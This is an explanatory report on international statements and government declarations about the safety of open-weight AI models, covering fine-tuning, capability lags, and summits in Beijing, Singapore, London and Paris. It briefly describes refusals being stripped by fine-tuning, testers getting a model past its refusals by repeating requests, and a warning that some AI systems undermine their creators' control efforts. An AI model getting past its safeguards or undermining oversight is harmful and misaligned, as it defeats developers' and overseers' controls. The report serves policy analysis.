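# International cooperation on the safety of open-weight AI models: the joint statements of 2025 and the dispute over openness and safety controls

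## What is an open-weight model, and why does its safety cross borders?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. Most of the best-known systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models, are closed models, which stay on machines run by the developer or a partner. Users reach them through a website, an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer keep supervising how people use the model, which is mostly impossible once a model has been published. Because people in any country can download a published model, a developer's decision to release it under one government's rules makes it available in every other country too.

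From December 2024 through 2025, researchers, governments and companies issued joint statements that bear on this problem. Most deal with AI in general and mention openness only in a clause or two. Tests, release policies and talks between the United States and China followed some of these statements in 2026.

### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, hundreds of billions of them or more in the leading models. Training means adjusting these numbers until the predictions become good, which takes an enormous amount of computing power. The trained weights fit into a set of files. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) single out the weights as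 the part of a release that matters most for governance, because access to them lets a user repurpose the model.

Repurposing usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests. These refusals are one kind of safeguard. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm, whether it is in the weights or in the service around them. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, which Özcan and colleagues say takes almost no money or effort. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, warns that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

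People and official documents often call all open-weight models "open source". Strictly, open-source AI means a model released with what others need to study and rebuild it, and very few models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that also defines open-source software. None of them included the information about training data that the definition requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did release a fully open national model, with its weights, data and training code.

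Models vary in how open they are, including in their licences and the timing of their release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classes the weights of DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted and those of Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted in use. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files, only in November. These finer differences matter little for misuse, because a person who wants to remove a safeguard needs the weights but not the original training data.

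### What a developer gives up by publishing

When someone uses a closed model, their request goes to a server, where the model computes an answer and sends it back. The developer can intervene at any point in this process and can also decide who may send requests. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

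| Control | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can turn customers away or admit only a chosen circle | Gone: anyone with the files can run the model |
| Filters | Separate programs read requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Gone, unless the person running the copy installs them |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of misuse across many requests and ban accounts | Gone: private use leaves no trace with the developer |
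| Updates | A repaired safeguard reaches every user at once | Weakened: the developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off or go back to an earlier one | Gone: existing copies keep working |

All five depend on the request passing through a machine that the developer controls. Moonshot and Z.ai can still apply them to the versions they host themselves, but this affects only their customers, and someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to avoid the hosted versions. Tse and colleagues point out that labels on AI-generated text and images have the same weakness, because whoever runs the model locally can leave them off.

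The remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights, mainly refusals. In its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. Its testers got past refusals without reversing the training. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of their cyber tasks, they repeated the requests a few times and the model complied. Researchers are trying to build more durable safeguards.

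### Why nobody can take a release back

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, and the developer can ask it to, but by then copies and altered versions under new names are on private disks and other websites. Nobody keeps a register of who has them. A copy runs without any connection to its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off remotely.

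National law has the same problem. A government can forbid developers on its territory to publish a model, order a website within its reach to take one down, and punish residents who misuse one. It has no such power over someone abroad who already has the file. Licences don't solve this either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms expressly prohibited. They also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A country with strict rules is therefore exposed to whatever the least cautious capable developer in any country releases, and rules can be enforced reliably only before publication, in the developer's own country.

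Not everyone can run or fine-tune the largest models, because doing so requires a lot of hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier (the highest level of capability reached at a given time) the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate by Somala and Emberson that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

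### Who makes the leading models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads overall, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best at cybersecurity when Epoch AI compared them in October, before Kimi's weights came out. The leading American model is Ergo, whose weights Amazon (2026) published on 1 December. Amazon's list of rivals also includes Meta's Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, from France. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed models vary considerably by source.

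AISI tested only cyber capability. It gave 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert, to DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It also tested both models in simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an entire attack, from first access to final goal. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. AISI then matched each open model with the closed model that performed equally well and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older, in the simulated networks. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

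Epoch AI's October figure for how far open-weight models lag on cyber is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It is based on scores reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 got 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This lag is longer than the one AISI found, partly because Epoch counted back from the day of the comparison rather than from GLM-5.3's release at least a month earlier. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

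The gap is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. The gap grew even though Kimi had not changed, because under this method an open model falls one day further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's general index gave an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

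The choice of test may matter more than any of this. Across the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, open models trail by four to six months when the test questions are public and by eight to ten when they are private. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to tests they can see. Amazon's figures for Ergo's rivals fit this explanation. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training, Opus scored 85.3 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon has a model to sell, but it had no evident reason to favour Opus. However, Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, noted that Kimi launched behind only one closed model on a different Artificial Analysis index, which would make the gap almost nothing.

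Three to seven months is a reasonable summary of the lag behind closed models that the public can use, though the lag is longer on unfamiliar work. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before comparable tools circulate without the same safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded prematurely in June that the lag had already closed. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By the end of September, five months after Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the kind Anthropic had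 held back. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI's scores, which put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, also suggest that the two models were close.

The gap also affects marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. A release adds little if an equally capable model is already free to download, but it may add a lot if it is months ahead of every other downloadable model.

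### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of written steps before it answers. OpenAI had previewed the first prominent model of this kind, o1, the previous September. Raschka's method puts R1 at 130 days behind, which is the time between the two releases. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had come closer to the frontier in 2024, within 71 days. The benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, however, show the gap at its smallest around R1. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* plausibly attributes this to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models extremely quickly and releasing one sooner than many American companies did.

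The combination of a Chinese developer, a low price and a free download alarmed governments more than the number of days did. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI wrote that month that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Three days later Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and in early February Australia banned the company's products from government devices. Those orders covered the app and the hosted service but not the weights, and Microsoft was already offering R1 from its own servers. In Washington the wish to compete grew alongside the wish to restrict, and by July 2025 Özcan and colleagues saw signs of growing support for making the United States the leader in open-weight AI.

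## What have researchers from different countries agreed on?

About six weeks before DeepSeek published R1, an international group of experts met at Peking University to discuss how countries could jointly manage the risks of open models. The workshop's text, *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security*, is entirely about this subject, which most later statements cover in a clause or two.

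### The Beijing workshop of December 2024

The university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence hosted the workshop on 10 and 11 December. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, led the discussion and published the text. Its director, Daniel Castro, argued in ITIF's *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (2024) that countries competing for leadership in AI "do not need to compete on developing the foundations for AI safety". He thought open models were a good place to start because they are already public.

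Half of the 18 priorities concern who gets to take part. The participants wanted global safety forums to admit countries without an AI safety institute. China was then one of these countries. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to these institutes was introduced only in February 2025. The participants also wanted conferences in places where researchers from every region can get a visa, more resources for underrepresented regions, and regular exchange between developers of open and closed models. They asked governments, universities and laboratories not to restrict joint research through policy or funding decisions, and asked governments to formally designate the safety of open-source AI as a critical area for collaboration. The obstacles they wanted to remove were real, though many were not specific to AI.

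The four priorities on standards are more specific and include a call for "consistent protocols" for reporting AI safety incidents across countries and institutions, possibly with incentives to report. This matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer that has published the weights usually learns of misuse only if a victim, an investigator or a hosting company reports it. A working protocol would have to specify what counts as an incident, who receives the report, and whether a company that reports its own failures gets any protection. The workshop settled none of these questions, and governments have been slow to do so since. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined how well 24 countries were prepared as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and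 sharing near misses.

Another of the workshop's priorities is headed as clarifying who owns the development of standards for open-source AI, but under that heading the workshop only called for people to "advance discussions" on the question. It named two candidates. Standards development organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, work slowly, but China and the United States both have a seat in them. AI safety institutes have staff who test models, but only a small group of governments had such institutes in 2024. Choosing between the two also decides which countries write the standards, which may be why the workshop left the matter open.

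The participants also lacked a common vocabulary. They used "open-source AI" without defining it, and one of their priorities was to reach "a shared understanding" of its scope and risks. They asked for attention to differences in how countries use words such as "safety" and "security". Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*, so Chinese and American officials can sign the same sentence but interpret it differently.

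The participants' most ambitious request was for methods of evaluating open-source models "that can be trusted globally, even between countries with strained relationships". Open-weight models suit this purpose unusually well. An American laboratory that doubts a Chinese result on a closed model has to ask the developer for access and cannot be sure of getting the same version. With an open-weight model, both sides can download the same files, run the same test and compare the answers without relying on each other's word. But the weights are private until the model is published, and by then a bad result comes too late to stop the release. For such testing to prevent a dangerous release, the developer would have to admit testers whom a rival country trusts while the model was still private, which the participants did not ask for.

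The participants' priorities include "high-impact, high-likelihood risks". That phrase could exclude an unlikely attack that kills a very large number of people, which is the harm many people fear most from open weights. The participants also said that researchers should concentrate on marginal risk, the additional risk that comes from wide availability, and ensure that someone mitigates it. This sensibly sets aside harms that a person could cause just as easily with a search engine. But marginal risk has to be measured against a baseline, and the participants did not choose one. They also gave the task to researchers, who mostly do not decide what gets published.

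The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which keeps participants' identities and affiliations confidential unless they consent, so the statement has no signatories and outsiders don't know who agreed to it. According to a note at the end, participants may disagree with "some or all parts" of it. Its 18 priorities have no deadlines, no thresholds of capability or risk at which somebody has to act, and no named body responsible for carrying them out. The statement is useful evidence of what experts from rival countries were willing to discuss in December 2024, but it doesn't show that any government, or any company with weights to publish, accepted an obligation.

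### The Columbia Convening and the case for openness

Three weeks before the Beijing workshop, on 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part. The proceedings appeared in June 2025 as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). Its co-authors include staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face, as well as Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. None lists an affiliation in mainland China.

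The Beijing participants had treated openness as a source of benefits and risks. François and colleagues see it mainly as a means to safety. They write that it "can enhance safety by enabling independent scrutiny, decentralised mitigation, and culturally plural oversight". They start from the idea that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model inside it. They mention speech-to-text tools that put made-up treatments into patients' medical records. Whether such a tool does harm depends partly on the model, but also on the checks around it and how the clinic uses it. A company that builds on an open model can inspect and change every part of the system, and no supplier can replace the model overnight with a version that behaves differently. Outside researchers can also study the model's internal workings.

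According to the proceedings, the practical problem is that safety tools for open models are scattered. Customers of a closed model usually get content filters with the service, while those who build on an open model have to assemble their own from tools that duplicate each other and often do not work together. The proceedings therefore end with a research programme that calls for better content filters, shared safety infrastructure, safeguards for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), broader classifications of harm, and more say for the communities that AI affects. The organisers contributed this agenda to the French government's AI Action Summit of February 2025.

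The programme is good for people who want their products to be safe, but it does much less about people who don't, since they can leave the filters out. François and colleagues count deliberate misuse, including bioterrorism, among the risks. They defend openness with an argument from officials at the American cybersecurity agency CISA that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, since attackers will often obtain such tools anyway. This argument weakens as the marginal risk of a release grows.

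The Convening continued the position of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed in 2023 and which called openness "an antidote, not a poison". Three of the signatories, Alondra Nelson, Marietje Schaake and Arvind Narayanan, later became senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The defenders of openness and those who warn about open weights therefore overlap.

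### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. Its editors drafted it from the first International AI Safety Report and the research agendas of bodies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI, then revised it in several rounds until it held points of broad agreement. They sorted the research into three areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems already in use. This method is biased against contested proposals, because one that several participants reject is unlikely to survive the revisions.

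Singapore's government repeated the exercise in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. The list includes nobody from CAISI or from the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

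This edition has a separate section on open-weight models. Their safety is one of three research priorities that the editors call critical because of the previous year's developments. The editors acknowledge that open weights distribute power, reduce single points of failure and make safety research easier. But users can also alter the models at will, run them without oversight and spread them "irreversibly on the web". The editors call managing these risks "fundamentally challenging".

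Before a model is released, the researchers want developers to find out the worst it could do by deliberately retraining it for harm, a test that Bengio and colleagues describe as "currently uncommon in practice". They also call for research on durably removing dangerous knowledge from finished models and on better filtering of pretraining data, which the editors consider the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. After release, they want work on tracing where harmful versions come from and preparing society for misuse, because prevention alone will not be enough. Priorities differ by type of harm. For AI-generated sexual abuse images, the editors think the science is fairly mature and the main obstacles are easily removed safeguards, limited adoption and a lack of common standards.

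The editors argue that competitors would share such work because it is an "area of mutual interest", their term for research and information that rivals can exchange without giving up much. Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety in this way. The clearest example in AI is a shared filter for material such as bioweapon protocols, because the filter is easy to pass on and no developer gains anything by keeping such material in its training data. The editors then apply the term to managing open-weight risks as a whole, arguing that the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

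A biological filter places little burden on its user, but a firm that publishes its weights loses customers if it postpones a release while its competitors go ahead. Governments may all want fewer dangerous releases even if some companies have no interest in holding back their own.

In one passage, the editors come close to addressing whether weights should be withheld. They write that some models, "even with safeguards", might enable acute misuse if released openly, that others might concentrate power or hinder science if kept closed, and that still others might be dangerous either way. They give no criterion for telling the three kinds apart. They list agreed risk thresholds among the subjects that need research, but they define policy research as out of scope.

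The gap soon became more noticeable. The editors reported that scientists widely expected cyber capabilities on the level of Claude Mythos Preview to spread within months, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards. By the end of September, two months after publication, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had come close to that level.

### The International Dialogues: from Shanghai to London

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller gatherings whose participants sign statements by name. Bengio, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, began the series in 2023. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Safe AI Forum hosted the fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.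 Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the former diplomat Fu Ying, an Anthropic researcher and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

The researchers focused on loss of control, warning that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They wanted developers of advanced models to give assurances of safety by evaluating them before release and monitoring them before and after it. They also proposed global red lines (actions AI must never take), an international body to coordinate verification, and more research on systems that are safe by design. Open-weight models do not appear in the organisers' summary or Concordia AI's account. Yet the request for monitoring after release would affect them most, and a strict requirement would be difficult to reconcile with publishing weights at all.

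Nine months later, the same series addressed open weights directly. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell were among those who met in London in April 2026. The signatories predicted that, within a year, attackers with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. The full text, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), asks governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyber capability that "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and to set them "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The signatories considered delay particularly important for "frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible".

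The signatories treated biology differently, saying that only vetted users should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets until defences mature. For open-weight models, they recommended filtering pretraining data, which they thought might slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but would not be a lasting solution on its own. Together, these proposals would let developers publish models that had never learned the dangerous material and restrict access to models that had.

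The signatories did not propose a comparable filter for cyberattacks, probably because the skills needed for them overlap too much with ordinary programming. Removing a few kinds of virology text doesn't affect most users, but a model that cannot find flaws in code programs poorly. That leaves delay as the main protection, which only helps if defenders use the time to repair their software.

### AIR Net and the World Internet Conference

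A third group of researchers, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), produced a statement late in 2025 that contains nothing about open models. AIR Net works under the Alliance of International Science Organizations, a body linked to China's Belt and Road programme. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chair the network, and its members come from China, Germany, Brazil, Russia and elsewhere.

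AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) says researchers have a duty to society to prepare scientific foundations for more than one path of AI development, warn of ethical risks and help remove them, supply evidence for policy, and both listen to the public and inform it. These duties apply to all AI, including open-weight models, which the paper does not address separately. A lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the omission, since AIR Net's members include Bengüsu Özcan, co-author of *Beyond the Binary*.

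Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh made more specific recommendations a year later in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which they led with Qiao Qian of Renmin University. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November 2026, with contributions from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Huawei as well as European researchers and standards experts. Qiao and colleagues recommend coordinated governance of "agents and open models" so that authorities can detect risks promptly, respond in proportion to their severity, and trace who is responsible.

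Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, Qiao and colleagues also recommend tests before deployment, limits on capability agreed beforehand, and a way for people to take over a system, restrict it, return it to an earlier version or switch it off. Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer return it to an earlier version or switch it off. Applied strictly, the standard would therefore keep the most dangerous models closed, including those of Chinese companies, which may be further than the researchers intended to go. They present their conclusions as scholarly assessments, not as the position of any institution or country.

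### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has closer ties to governments than any of these texts. Representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD sit on its advisory panel, but they give only technical feedback. The report offers agreement on evidence, and neither it nor the panel endorses any policy.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) credits open-weight models with significant benefits for research, access and transparency, and notes that safety techniques developed on open models are often adopted in closed ones. It also identifies a loss of oversight as a drawback. For example, modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

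The 2026 edition maintains this assessment. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models was harder to prevent and trace.

### Where the agreement stops

The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence of broad consensus than their number suggests, because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the Singapore steering committee and signed the statements from Shanghai and London. Yao and Zhang advise the report, sit on the same committee and signed the same two statements. Brian Tse of Concordia AI helped steer the Singapore process, signed in Shanghai and belongs to AIR Net. A small international community has reached a common view, and repeated meetings have made it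 easier to express. The Columbia Convening offers more independent evidence, because it drew on a different group that was more enthusiastic about openness. Its participants also wanted shared tools, better tests and more public research.

The common ground is research and evaluation. Experts who disagree about whether open weights are good for safety can still agree to measure what a model does after someone retrains it, and such tests may help either side. Publishing the test methods does little harm, as long as they do not amount to instructions for an attack. The Beijing participants wanted rival countries to trust each other's results, the Singapore editors wanted models tested under harmful retraining, and the World Internet Conference experts wanted evidence that could be compared across countries. These requests are compatible, and laboratories can start on them without a treaty.

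A decision not to publish a model is harder to agree on, because some parties would lose by it. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so a rule that restrained only publication would hurt them more than the American laboratories that keep their best models closed, whether or not that was intended. It would also hurt universities and poorer countries, which rely on free models and whose inclusion the Beijing participants had ranked first. People also disagree about the risk. Those who expect attackers to obtain equivalent tools anyway see little benefit in holding a model back, whereas the London signatories valued a delay because it would give time to assess the risk and repair weaknesses.

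Vague prohibitions are easier to sign than specific ones. At the International Dialogues' meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed prohibiting the development of AI that enables cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of the signatories. In 2026 the company published GLM-5.3. Whether that model's cyber abilities fall under the proposed prohibition depends on how much help with an attack is too much, which the signatories had not specified. The London statement comes closer to a usable rule because it connects a threshold to a consequence. But its signatories left governments and developers to set the threshold, and named no level of capability at which a company should withhold a model's weights.

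## What have governments signed, and what does it oblige them to do?

The scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted governments to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities through a legal compact. Governments had already been issuing declarations on AI for more than a year, and they issued more afterward, but none of these declarations contains such a threshold. Most deal with AI in general. When governments mention open models, they usually promise to promote them, and they address misuse in a separate paragraph, if at all.

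A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A declaration is a political promise, so a government that breaks one may damage its reputation, but no court can force it to comply. The exact wording therefore matters, because critics can confront a government with a promise it has ignored only if the promise was specific.

### The Paris summit statement

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek published R1. It was the third in a series that began with Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul in 2024. According to Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, the Bletchley discussions treated open-source AI as a risk, whereas in Paris there was "a growing recognition" that openness is essential to safety. The final statement favours open models but does not say that openness makes AI safer.

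The participants in the AI Action Summit based their work on three principles: science, solutions and policy standards. They describe the second as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries [sic] frameworks", which leaves each country free to restrict open models under its own rules. Their list of priorities also includes the word "open", next to "inclusive", "transparent", "safe" and "secure", but there it describes AI in general and could mean many things.

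The participants wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". They praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. Diplomats use "note" for things they acknowledge without endorsing. The participants promised to keep working on only one kind of harmful use, the risk to information integrity, which covers false and manipulated content. They did not mention that somebody might use a model to plan an attack.

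The Canadian government's copy lists 58 states, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) puts the total at 61.

France, the host, had its own reasons to favour openness. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) links French policy to the rise of Mistral, a Paris start-up that became Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models. Mistral raised 105 million euros in June 2023. Cédric O, a co-founder and former minister, warned that the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act could kill the company. By the end of 2023, France was opposing rules for general-purpose models that it had proposed 18 months earlier. This reversal began more than a year before Donald Trump returned to office.

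### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The British government's public explanation for not signing hardly changed over time. During the summit, a spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found parts of it lacking. In a letter of 24 July 2025 to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same two reasons: the text did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also denied following Washington.

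Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, doubted this explanation, saying in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. His doubt is fair, since both British objections concern things missing from the text, and a government can sign a statement that lacks detail while asking for a better one. Britain signed an even less detailed statement at the G7 four months later.

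The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials had raised concerns about the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI", words that appear in the closing paragraph of the final text. These reports are second-hand, and the best official evidence of the American reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February.

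Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and called for international rules that foster AI technology instead of strangling it. He also complained that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*, 2025). The position hardened in September, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, so the United States probably objected to more than the statement's wording.

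Britain refused to sign because it thought the statement was too vague about governance and security. The United States also refused, apparently because it thought the statement invited too much governance. Neither government publicly cited the clause on open models as a reason.

Vance warned that partnering with cheap suppliers from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. The warning fits hosted Chinese AI services, which receive their users' data and can change or stop at any time. It fits downloaded weights less well, because a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends nothing back to China, though it still has to trust that nobody trained hidden behaviour into the model.

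### The Paris Charter

On 11 February, ten governments endorsed a second text in Paris, *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025). They were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Openness is the first of the charter's principles, and the governments wrote that it "drives progress in science, catalyzes innovation and enables competition".

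The ten countries observed that openness in AI depends largely on a few actors' decisions to partly open their models, a concern that rarely comes up in debates on misuse. A company that publishes its weights today may keep its next model closed, and countries that have built services on the old one would then fall behind. The ten concluded that "a resilient ecosystem is needed to support the development of open models", with standards, tools and good practices. MLex's *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025) summarised this as a commitment to create such an ecosystem, but in the quoted sentence the countries say only that one is needed and do not commit to doing anything.

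The signatories reaffirmed a general commitment to prevent and mitigate damage from "the use and abuse of AI". They also agreed that nobody should develop or deploy AI where it is incompatible with international human rights law. They did not apply either principle to open models, or say what a developer should do before publishing one.

The Charter's signatories set a deadline, which is rare in this field. They had until 30 June 2025 to identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives "in select areas of collaboration". They did not say where they would publish the result or who would judge it. A new partnership with similar aims, Current AI (2025), started on the same day as the Charter. Its aims include promoting open standards and tools.

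France is the only signatory with a leading open-weight developer. The United States and China did not join, so the Charter mostly reflects the interests of countries that use open models. India, which had co-hosted the Paris summit, held the next one in February 2026. The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026.

### The G7: from prosperity to definitions

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, includes both countries that refused to sign in Paris. Its leaders met in Alberta, Canada, in June 2025 and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in it. The leaders promised to promote economic growth, meet AI's demand for energy and help small and medium-sized businesses adopt the technology. Their main concerns were the strain on power grids and the danger that some people would miss out on the technological revolution. They did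 not mention deepfake fraud or biological threats.

This was a sharp change from 2023, when the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct that recommended testing advanced models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. Kraus attributes the shift mainly to the Trump administration, but also to competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. The change was awkward for Britain, which had criticised the Paris statement for avoiding hard questions about national security and now endorsed a statement that hardly raised them.

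The leaders in Alberta promised wider access to AI, which differs from openness because a small firm can get access by subscribing to a closed model. The group addressed openness as a separate subject a year later. On 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) published a *Vision on AI Openness*, which they called a "non-binding reference". They were concerned about "open washing", or advertising a model as more open than it is.

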